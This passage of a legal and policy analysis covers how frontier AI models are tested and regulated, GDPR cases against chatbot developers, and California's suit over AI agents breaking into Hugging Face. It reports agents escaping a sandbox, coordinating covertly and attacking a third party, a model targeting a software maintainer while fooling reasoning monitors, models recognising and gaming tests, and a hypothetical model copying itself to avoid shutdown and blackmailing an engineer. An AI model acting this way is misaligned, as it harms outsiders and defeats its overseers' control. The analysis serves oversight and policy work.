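| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, and most failures would do much less damage than a catastrophe. But showing that a model will almost never do something terrible takes evidence on this scale, and tests of AI agents rarely provide nearly that much. If all 43 of UK AISI's runs of Mythos 5 had shown no failures, a true failure rate of 7% would still have been plausible.

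At an assumed one cent each, testing 300,000 short answers would cost $3,000. Long tasks cost far more to test. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and even at 10 hours each, 300,000 runs would take 3 million hours of agent work. At an assumed $5 an hour, that would cost $15 million for one version of one model, and a significant update would require new trials.

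The rule also assumes that graders notice every failure. If they miss half, testers need twice as many clean trials to support the same claim. Anthropic found that one set of its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the earlier Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning convincingly described the internet as a simulation.

A company can examine far more cases by searching records of what its models have already done than by running new tests. After its incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found four incidents involving seven runs. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered no chance to attack anyone, so these figures don't give a failure rate. But if the worst behaviour is this rare in a company's records,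 a few thousand tests before release could easily miss it.

### When an attacker picks the question

The rule of three gives an average over inputs like those in the test, but attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Suppose that one prompt in 10 million gets a model to give dangerous help. A random sample of 300,000 prompts has a 97% chance of containing none of them, so the model would probably pass. An attacker who finds such a prompt can use it repeatedly and share it. The failure rate would be 1 in 10 million for ordinary users and close to 100% for the attacker.

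Developers therefore also pay experts to attack their models, and the AI Act requires such adversarial testing for models with systemic risk. This is better evidence about misuse than a random sample, but it has no equivalent of the 3/*n* bound. If 20 experts find nothing in two weeks, or roughly 1,600 hours of work, the model can probably resist people of similar skill for about that long. If 10,000 people each spent one evening trying after its release, they would put in many times as much effort, and only one of them would have to succeed.

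A test can support a stronger claim when a model is incapable of the dangerous task. If experts try hard to make a model write a working attack on a power grid and fail, a criminal with a clever prompt is unlikely to succeed. This is probably the best argument for the safety of weaker models. It becomes less useful as models improve, because developers must then show that a capable model will refuse.

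### Volkswagen's test mode

Tests also become less reliable when a company's sales depend on the result. Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known precedent. To sell them in the United States, the company had to keep their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, below a legal limit. The official test ran each car through a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen installed software that switched the emission controls fully on when it detected the test and turned them down in ordinary driving.

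In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in two Volkswagen models and measured on-road emissions of up to 35 times the limit. They published the results in May 2014. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the violation public in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The limit itself was good by the standards of AI testing, because it applied to a substance known to harm people and instruments measured that substance accurately. The test failed because it was predictable enough for software to recognise. The EU responded by adding tests on public roads from 2017.

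Carmakers could also distort results without breaking the law. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that commissioned the West Virginia study, found that the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions from new European cars grew from about 9% in 2001 to about 40% in 2015. Much of the increase came from carmakers designing cars to do well on the test and using every tolerance the rules allowed.

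AI developers face both problems, and the first can arise without fraud. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect tests, but a model may learn to detect them during training. Li and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3 model began reasoning about how to game tests purely as a result of training to make it more capable.

The lawful kind of distortion is harder to avoid. When a developer finds a failure and trains the model to correct it, a better score may mean that the model is safer or only that it has learned the test. The developer can check this with a test that played no part in the training. Anthropic did so and found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning on such a test. But unless a regulator ran its own test, it would have to trust the company that the test had stayed separate.

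The closest equivalent to a road test would combine unannounced tests with checks on real use. Regulators would also have to keep changing the questions. This would make a pass mark less attractive in law, because companies would no longer know in advance exactly what they had to achieve, and scores from different years would be hard to compare.

### Why failing tells more than passing

The emissions case is also a good argument for testing. Drivers could not have noticed the extra nitrogen oxides, and no asthma patient could have traced an attack to a particular car. Owners sued Volkswagen in large numbers, but only after researchers had measured the exhaust.

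Tests can expose an AI model's dangers before anyone has a legal claim to bring. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's work as finding potential risks before they reach the public, which is why it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions. In one test, the model Mythos 5 targeted a software maintainer. The maintainer suffered no known damage and would have had little to sue over, but the attempt revealed a serious fault in the model. It also put the maintainer, who had no part in the test, at risk, and UK AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

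A failed test can be useful evidence that a model is dangerous even if a passed test doesn't show that a model is safe. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a test catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 2% of safe ones. A model that fails has a 77% chance of being dangerous. One that passes still has a 4% chance, down from 10%.

If models become better at recognising the test, it may catch only 20% of the dangerous ones. A pass is then weak evidence of safety, because it lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 8%. A failure still raises that chance to 53%.

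Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a model's bad behaviour as important evidence even when its reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer may object that the model failed only because it had correctly worked out that the situation wasn't real, and Li and colleagues accept that this can happen. But the Mythos 5 incidents support the recommendation, because the model was dealing with real people and systems.

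A law could therefore reasonably let a failed test delay a release until the developer had explained or corrected the failure, without treating a passed test as proof of safety. Such a rule would also give developers a reason to choose easy tests. Anthropic says that its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe, and that it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. The gap seems to have been an honest oversight, but a company would have less reason to look for other gaps if a failed test could delay its release.

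## Do GDPR claims reach frontier developers?

GDPR rights worked against credit scores partly because a credit agency keeps a file on each person. OQ and CK could ask what was in their files and challenge the scores. A large language model has no such files. It learns from trillions of words, many about identifiable people, and stores what it learns in billions of numerical parameters, none of which belongs to a particular person. But the GDPR applies whenever a developer uses personal data, regardless of the model's compute or test scores. In 2023 an Italian regulator used it to force ChatGPT offline in Italy within two weeks of a data leak.

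### Italy's ban and fine

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' card numbers. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after press reports. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there.

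The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali later fined OpenAI in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which shows that its concerns went well beyond the leak. It suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data. The GDPR requires one, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that people's own interests do not outweigh. The Garante also objected that ChatGPT made false statements about people, that OpenAI told them too little about how it used their data, and that nothing kept children under 13 from using ChatGPT.

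On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI took nine measures, seven by the end of the month. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had taken those seven, and Italians regained access. The company had published a notice about training, created forms for objecting and requesting deletion, and started asking users' ages. It had made less progress on correcting false statements. The Garante wanted people to be able to have these corrected or, if that was technically impossible, to have their data deleted. OpenAI replied that it was still researching how to correct such statements and that people could send in requests.

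The formal case took much longer. On 2 November 2024, more than 19 months after the leak, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had not reported the leak to the Garante, had not identified a legal basis before it started training, had informed people poorly and had no age verification. OpenAI had also failed to run an earlier campaign as ordered. OpenAI challenged the decision in the Court of Rome, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that the company guaranteed the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026.

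### The one-stop-shop

The judgment depends on the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. A company that handles people's data across several EU countries answers mainly to one lead authority, in the country of its main or only EU establishment. Other authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where all the authorities are represented, settles disputes. If a company has no EU establishment, each national authority can act against it separately.

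OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It set up an Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the ChatGPT data leak. That company was due to take charge of European users' data on 15 February 2024. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* described the move as an attempt to reduce regulatory friction. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised the company as OpenAI's EU establishment on the same date. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had opened formal proceedings 20 days earlier. It sent the DPC its material on the violations it considered ongoing and kept responsibility for those it considered finished.

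The Court of Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) held that the Garante should have handed over the whole case. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless another authority has already made a final decision. The Garante argued that this rule applied only to continuing violations, because the opinion's stated focus is "mainly" on those. The court read "mainly" as describing which cases are most common. It added that under the Garante's approach, a judge would have to examine the merits of a case to determine which authority could decide it.

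The court decided none of OpenAI's nine other grounds, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, whether it should have reported the leak to the Garante or whether the fine was excessive. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) says that the case file "merely changes hands" and that Ireland will presumably deal with the allegations.

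In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Christakis and Monga argue that the court never showed how Ireland could have power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. A company must report a leak within 72 hours of learning of it, and that deadline seems to have passed before OpenAI's Irish company existed. No other authority has power over that violation if Ireland has none.

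The 2019 opinion says the new lead authority continues the case, so the court had some reason to assume that Ireland could do so. But the ruling does create the incentive Christakis and Monga describe. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could take the case away from all but one of them by gaining recognition in a single country before any of them reached a final decision. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice should settle the question.

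As of June, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court (PPC Land, 2026), and there seems to be no public report that it has. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists no new inquiry into OpenAI.

The Garante can still fine companies that have no EU establishment. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, the defendant in *Garcia*, €158,000 for informing users poorly and doing too little to protect minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The company was also late to appoint an EU representative, which the GDPR requires only of companies without an EU establishment.

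### Ireland's negotiations

Many large US technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission handles most GDPR questions about frontier developers. It tries to settle many of them before a product launches. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which officials try to influence a product's design before the company starts using people's data.

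This approach has changed what companies do. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that in June 2024 the DPC got Meta to pause its plan to train language models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices, better ways to object and steps to remove identifying details. The DPC was tougher on X. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop the company from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and the following month X agreed to stop permanently.

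After that agreement, the DPC opened an inquiry in 2025 into Grok's training. In February 2026 it announced another, into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had apparently made with Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) reports a further result. Several companies had planned to train models on what their AI agents found in users' email and direct messages, but they have promised not to. This also protects people who wrote to those users without knowing an agent was involved. The promise covers only training, so agents can still read the messages.

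Such promises come faster than fines, but outsiders can't easily check them or learn from them what the law requires. The December statement names no company. *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that after a year of negotiation the DPC has still not approved Meta's AI training or found it compliant. Another company planning similar training would have to guess which of Meta's changes were legally necessary.

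People who complain on their own wait longer. The *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), describes one person who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all their data used in training. They were dissatisfied with the reply and complained to the Dutch authority, which passed the case to the DPC in April 2024. The DPC wrote to OpenAI almost six months later, and OpenAI answered in three weeks.

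OpenAI supplied the data it held. The person replied that their data was still not easily accessible, and objected to its use in training. OpenAI explained that its training data was not indexed by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but did not find this person's. It promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs. The DPC asked the person to say if they were not satisfied. It received no reply, treated the complaint as resolved, and closed it in May 2025, 23 months after the original request.

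### Two rulings in Cologne

A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sought an urgent injunction just before Meta resumed training AI on users' public posts. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on 23 May 2025, less than six weeks after Meta announced that it would resume. After a preliminary review, the court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI and could not achieve the same result by less intrusive means. It gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public, that users could object or make their posts private, and that Meta had removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses.

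Consumer groups did better on a narrower question. On 17 September 2026 the Regional Court of Cologne barred the company behind Snapchat in Germany from using people's conversations with its chatbot, My AI, for advertising without a legal basis. It also banned pre-ticked consent boxes and the default selection of alcohol and gambling as ad topics for minors. Rijo (2026) reports in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats* that Snap faces a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations won these orders for everyone affected, without anyone having to sign up.

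The Snap case took almost three years from the federation's first warning letter. The order binds the company that collected the chats but does not cover the model behind My AI, which is based on ChatGPT. The two Cologne cases suggest that German courts will readily police what a company does with a person's chats but are more hesitant to interfere with training. This reading is tentative because the Meta ruling was only interim.

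### Is there personal data inside the model?

The privacy group noyb has tested whether people can have a model's errors about them corrected. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and that blocking it would mean blocking all information about that person. The authority passed the complaint to the DPC, which was still handling it in March 2025.

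That month noyb filed a more serious complaint in Norway. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and asked the authority to make OpenAI delete it and adjust the model. Neither complaint seems to have led to a published decision.

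GDPR claims against frontier developers depend on whether the model itself holds personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model does not, because it stores statistical relations between fragments of words. On that view, people have rights over the training data and the chatbot's answers, but not over the model. The opposing argument is that models memorise some of their training text. In 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce real people's contact details by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

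In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said in Opinion 28/2024, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission had requested, that authorities must decide case by case whether an AI model is anonymous. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract that data directly from the model or obtain it through prompts, using any means reasonably likely to be used. This test is hard to meet for a model that can output details about millions of people. But each authority must still judge a technical question on which the developer has most of the evidence.

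The opinion also says that an authority can order a company to erase a model it developed unlawfully if milder measures would not be enough. Erasure would be the strongest remedy in the GDPR, and it would remove the model's dangerous abilities along with the personal data. But the developer could train a replacement on lawful data, and the replacement would probably have much the same abilities.

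The legal basis for training may soon become less contentious. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would recognise AI training as a legitimate interest and narrow the definition of personal data. Under the original proposal, people could still object to training. PPC Land links the proposal partly to years of inconsistent enforcement. In June 2026 the changes were still a proposal, and they are separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July. If they become law, complaints like those in the Italian case will have to rely more on transparency, accuracy and children's data.

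### What changed, and how quickly

| Action | Time to a result | Remedy | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ban on ChatGPT | 10 days from leak to ban | Notices, objection forms and an age check | None on the existing model; objections affect later training |
| Italy's fine on OpenAI | 19 months from leak to fine; annulled after 36 | None left | None |
| Individual request to OpenAI | 23 months from request to closure | Copy of data | Promised filter on future training |
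| Ireland's talks with Meta | Training paused for nearly a year | Better notices and objection tools | Delay; some identifying data removed |
| Ireland's case against X | About a month in court | Promise to stop | European posts kept out of training |
| Cologne injunction case against Meta | Under 6 weeks from Meta's announcement | Refused | None |
| Cologne ruling on Snap | 35 months from warning letter | Limits on advertising | None |
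| noyb's first complaint on accuracy | Undecided after 11 months | None known | None known |
| Ireland's talks on private messages | Weeks | Promise not to train on them | Messages kept out of training |

The quick results came from regulators who threatened to stop a product or a use of data. Cases that tried to establish who was right took years or ended without an answer. None of these actions seems to have required a developer to alter a model it had already trained.

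Keeping data out of future training would not make a model much less capable either. Suppose a million Europeans object, and each had contributed 10,000 tokens to a training set of 15 trillion:

(1,000,000 × 10,000) ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.07%

Losing that share of the text would matter to the people who wrote it, but it would hardly affect the model's skill at chemistry or hacking.

### Three frontier risks

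Anyone bringing a GDPR claim over a frontier risk would have to identify a data subject (the person whose data is at issue) and show that a controller misused the data. To prevent the harm, they would also have to bring the claim before it happened.

The GDPR offers the least protection when a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Suppose a model guides an attacker through growing a virus that kills thousands. The model learned the method from scientific papers and did not use the victims' data, so their families would have to sue under other laws. The scientists named on the papers are data subjects and could object to the use of their names, but a model trained without the names would still have learned the method. The attacker is also a data subject, so the developer needs a legal basis even to scan the attacker's chats for misuse.

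An autonomous cyberattack could lead to a GDPR claim only if it involved personal data, so an attack that shut down a power station without touching such data would not. If an AI agent copies or encrypts a hospital's patient records, every patient is a data subject and could complain as soon as they heard about it. Their obvious claim would be against the hospital, for poor security. To claim against the developer, they would probably have to show that it was a controller, meaning that it decided why and how to use the records. If a criminal gave the agent its instructions, the criminal made that decision. If the agent attacked on its own during the developer's tests, the developer looks more like the controller, but the law on this is unsettled.

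A developer might lose control of a model before any personal data is involved. The model could, for instance, copy itself to rented servers to avoid a shutdown, and nobody would yet have a GDPR claim. If it then read an engineer's emails and used them for blackmail, the engineer would be a data subject with a serious complaint, but the developer would already have lost control.

### Stopping a product early

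Defenders of the GDPR can reply that a data protection authority doesn't have to wait for an injured person to come forward. It can ban a company from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently, and almost every chatbot processes its users' data. The Garante took only ten days to act against ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, over a suspected violation. Such a ban can also bind a developer whose model falls below every compute threshold.

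Authorities keep this power after the Court of Rome's ruling. The court noted that any authority concerned can still take provisional measures in urgent cases. These measures last up to three months but can lead to wider action. In 2023 Norway's authority temporarily banned Meta from using people's behaviour to target adverts without consent, and later that year the EDPB had the ban extended across the European Economic Area. If a dangerous AI product also misused personal data, an authority could take it off the market while other regulators were still gathering evidence.

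The authority's power is limited because it must base its ban on the misuse of data. Tests showing that a chatbot could help design a weapon would not by themselves justify a GDPR ban, and a court might well annul a ban that used a privacy violation as a pretext. A company can also end a ban by fixing the data problem. OpenAI did so in 29 days, and its changes did not affect the capabilities of GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. A ban on serving the public would also not stop a developer from using a model internally.

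The GDPR's duty to assess risks in advance could in theory reach further, because the assessment must cover people's "rights and freedoms", a phrase broad enough to include the right to life. McCann FitzGerald reports that the DPC reviewed such an assessment for ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks by itself, and asked for a demonstration before its EU launch in July 2025. The review led OpenAI to give users clearer information. That same month, under its own safety framework, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry and added safeguards against its use for weapons. The GDPR gave the DPC no clear power to require either step.

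## One incident under both approaches: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. Nobody had instructed the agents to do this. The break-in was a small-scale example of two dangers that frontier AI laws are meant to address: cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI admits that it happened, so we can compare how regulators and courts responded to it.

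The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but they got out, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and called it "unprecedented" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). Their actions seemed mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation was scored. There are no reports of injuries.

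### Why SB 53 did not apply

OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. Pho reported that, according to the state, the break-in fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. But the law sets two conditions for a mandatory report, one about the model and one about the incident.

The condition about the model is that its training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 requires reports only for incidents involving models above that threshold, and encourages them for smaller models. OpenAI is almost certainly a frontier developer, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 exceeded the threshold, but it does not seem to have published the training compute of the models involved in this incident. The definition on the California Department of Technology's website also refers to a model that "was trained" with that much compute, so a model still in training might not count until its total passes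 10^26.

The second condition is that the event must be a "critical safety incident". SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

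The break-in doesn't fit the first or third kind, because nobody was hurt. It doesn't fit the second either, because there is no sign that it came near the law's limits of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It might fit the fourth, because the agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but the state would have had to show that they deceived the company and that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

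According to a later state review cited by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, the compute threshold kept such incidents outside the law. That may well be true of these models, but the threshold is probably not the only reason. Even if California had used the EU's threshold of 10^25, the break-in would have had to meet the definition of a critical safety incident, and it probably would not have.

The law's history also suggests that both conditions matter. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, which Wiener told Pho was a mistake. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a covered model acted autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That wording fits the break-in much better than SB 53's does. But SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26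 FLOP, so it would not have helped if the models were below it.

SB 53 did give the state some authority over OpenAI's internal testing, because a large developer must follow its own published safety framework. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the bill text from the California Legislature. But OpenAI wrote the framework itself, and a California State Assembly committee wrote in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, as the National Law Review explains, so that requirement would not have applied to models still under internal evaluation.

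The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has tried to use this part of the law. In September it said that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 by releasing new models without publishing risk assessments the company had promised, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation concerns later releases, and only the attorney general could take it to court, but it shows that SB 53 can hold a developer to its promises.

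### Proposals to close the gap

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

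OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in but may be too narrow. It would seem to exclude an agent shutting down a hospital's computers without exposing any records, or agents disabling OpenAI's own monitoring without leaving its network. If "frontier model" still meant a model above 10^26 FLOP, the change would also not cover efficient models below that threshold.

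California's November proposals for baseline standards and independent testing are broader. The Governor says they would also expand incident reporting, extend the testing to models still in training, and require verified plans for containing a model and shutting it down. A state agency made the proposals in consultation with four outside experts and the state's emergency services. They are recommendations, so legislators would still have to decide which incidents count.

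That choice is difficult because labs test models partly to provoke bad behaviour. If 500 agents each try a forbidden action ten times a day, a rule requiring a report of every attempt would produce 5,000 reports a day, while a rule limited to injuries would produce almost none. Singer and colleagues say California must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and they treat sorting that information as a separate design problem. A reasonable rule might require a prompt report whenever an agent leaves its permitted environment or disables monitoring, even if no one suffers a loss, and allow brief periodic summaries of failed attempts.

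### What the AI Office could ask

The EU's rules fit the break-in better, at least on paper. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including a cyberattack, even if no one is injured. But the duty depends on whether the AI Act covers the models, and lawyers disagree about models that a company uses only internally. If OpenAI planned to sell them in the EU, the Commission's view that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run would support the case that the Act covers them.

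The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. It might struggle to fine the company for what happened in July, but it could certainly ask whether the same weakness remained.

The Office's 24 August requests for information covered systemic-risk duties, which include reporting incidents. But there seems to be no public evidence that it asked OpenAI specifically about Hugging Face, or that OpenAI filed a report. The Office may have learned a great deal in private, but outsiders have no basis for giving it credit.

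### California's lawsuit

State attorneys general acted before anyone sued. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October.

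Bonta also had a connection with OpenAI that most prosecutors would lack. In 2025 he approved the company's restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico.

On 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on behalf of the state. Hugging Face is not the plaintiff. The state has yet to prove any of the allegations in its complaint.

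The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate containment or monitoring. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from its experimental models and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored obvious signs that agents had escaped the sandbox.

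The warning signs may be the state's best evidence, because a company that knows its agents can escape has a clear reason to stop the test. Removing safeguards is weaker evidence of recklessness, because testers often have to remove them to find out what a model can do, as UK AISI did in its cyber tests. A court would have to ask whether the sandbox was strong enough to make up for the missing safeguards.

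**Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI's testing broke this law and that the company deceived the public by promising strong safeguards while ignoring its own policies. As in the ChatGPT suits, the state generally has to show only that the statements were likely to mislead people, not that they caused a loss. But according to the state's own complaint, OpenAI had also warned about AI-assisted cyberattacks for almost ten years. The company will presumably argue that nobody could have thought its work was risk-free.

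A **public nuisance** is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as safe streets or clean water. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure and the public. The claim is useful because a court can order a defendant to remove a danger before the worst harm happens. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld an order making paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in homes, including homes where no child had yet been poisoned. But Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend public nuisance to the marketing of opioids, and a California judge might be equally reluctant to extend it to software testing.

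The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number is a poor guide to how serious the others were, because an agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page and one that broke into a company might both count as a loss of control.

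OpenAI allegedly refused to describe the full range of incidents. The complaint says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this is true, the state learned roughly how many incidents there were but little about what happened in them. A lawsuit gives the state better ways to find out, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents, let the state question its engineers under oath, and penalise the company if it refuses.

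Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money that people and organisations lost, and give up profits from the conduct. The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. How the court counts violations would matter enormously:

80 incidents × $2,500 = $200,000

1 million misled customers × $2,500 = $2.5 billion

The first sum would be negligible for OpenAI, while the second would be serious, but to get it the state would have to persuade a judge that each customer counts as a separate violation. An order to change how the company tests models could affect it more than either sum.

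### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says that since the break-in it has published a technical report and an independent report, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It has also created a framework for identifying and disclosing misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that conflicts with the company's instructions or goals. OpenAI says it will continue to work with the attorney general. It also says the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab".

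The complaint about being singled out has some truth, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, according to Constantin. But it is a poor legal defence, because American courts have held since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without radios, that a whole industry can be careless. If every lab knew its agents might escape, the state will also find it easier to argue that OpenAI should have expected an escape.

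OpenAI's point works better as an argument for regulation. Suppose the state wins an order requiring an independent inspection of every sandbox before a dangerous test. The order would bind only OpenAI. Its rivals might adopt inspections voluntarily, but they wouldn't have to unless the state sued them too. A statute would bind all of them from the same day. The judge would also have to write or approve technical rules for containing AI agents, with help from experts paid mostly by the two sides.

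The case has barely begun. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after being served, and by early December there was no sign of a ruling on whether the claims could proceed.

### The two approaches compared

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | California's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act after disclosure | No report due; 15 days from discovery if the incident had qualified | 34 days to general requests for information | About six weeks to an investigation, 118 days to a suit |
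| Information obtained | None through mandatory incident reporting | Unknown, because the exchanges are private | A count of more than 80 incidents; the state says details are missing |
| Power to change conduct | Penalties for breaking the act or the company's own framework | Demands to reduce risk, limits on a model, fines | Court orders and penalties, after proof or an urgent application |
| Dependence on harm | High for incident reports | Low for information requests | Low in law, but high in practice |

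The most useful early information came from OpenAI's own disclosure of the break-in and the reports it then published, not from any of these laws. OpenAI had an obvious reason to be open, since Hugging Face might have spoken first. A company that expected no outsider to find out would have less reason.

The lawsuit's main advantage here is public access. Even if SB 53 had required a report, that report would have been exempt from California's public records act, and the state's yearly summaries will be anonymous. That secrecy may encourage companies to be candid, and it keeps attackers from learning about weaknesses. But investors, customers and researchers learned of the 80 incidents because Bonta put the number in a public complaint, although the complaint gives only one side's selection of the facts.

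A regulator with suitable powers would be quicker at preventing a second break-in. The AI Office can demand that a company reduce a risk without first winning a trial, though the company may challenge the decision. California can ask a judge for an urgent injunction, but it must show on limited evidence that it is likely to win. OpenAI says it has improved its safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that was due to the threat of legal action, embarrassment, or a sincere wish to fix the problem.

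### If no outside company had been hit

If the agents had escaped the sandbox but stopped before reaching Hugging Face, SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report. The EU code might not have either, because no attack would have been completed. If the Act covered the models, OpenAI would still have had to address the flaw in its risk management, but the AI Office would have learned about the flaw only by asking the right question.

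Without a real attack, the state's deception claim would have been almost as strong, because it depends on whether OpenAI's statements about its safeguards matched what the company did. The nuisance claim would have been weaker, because the attack helped prove the danger. More importantly, Bonta might never have investigated, because the state learned of the other incidents only after the one at Hugging Face drew its attention.

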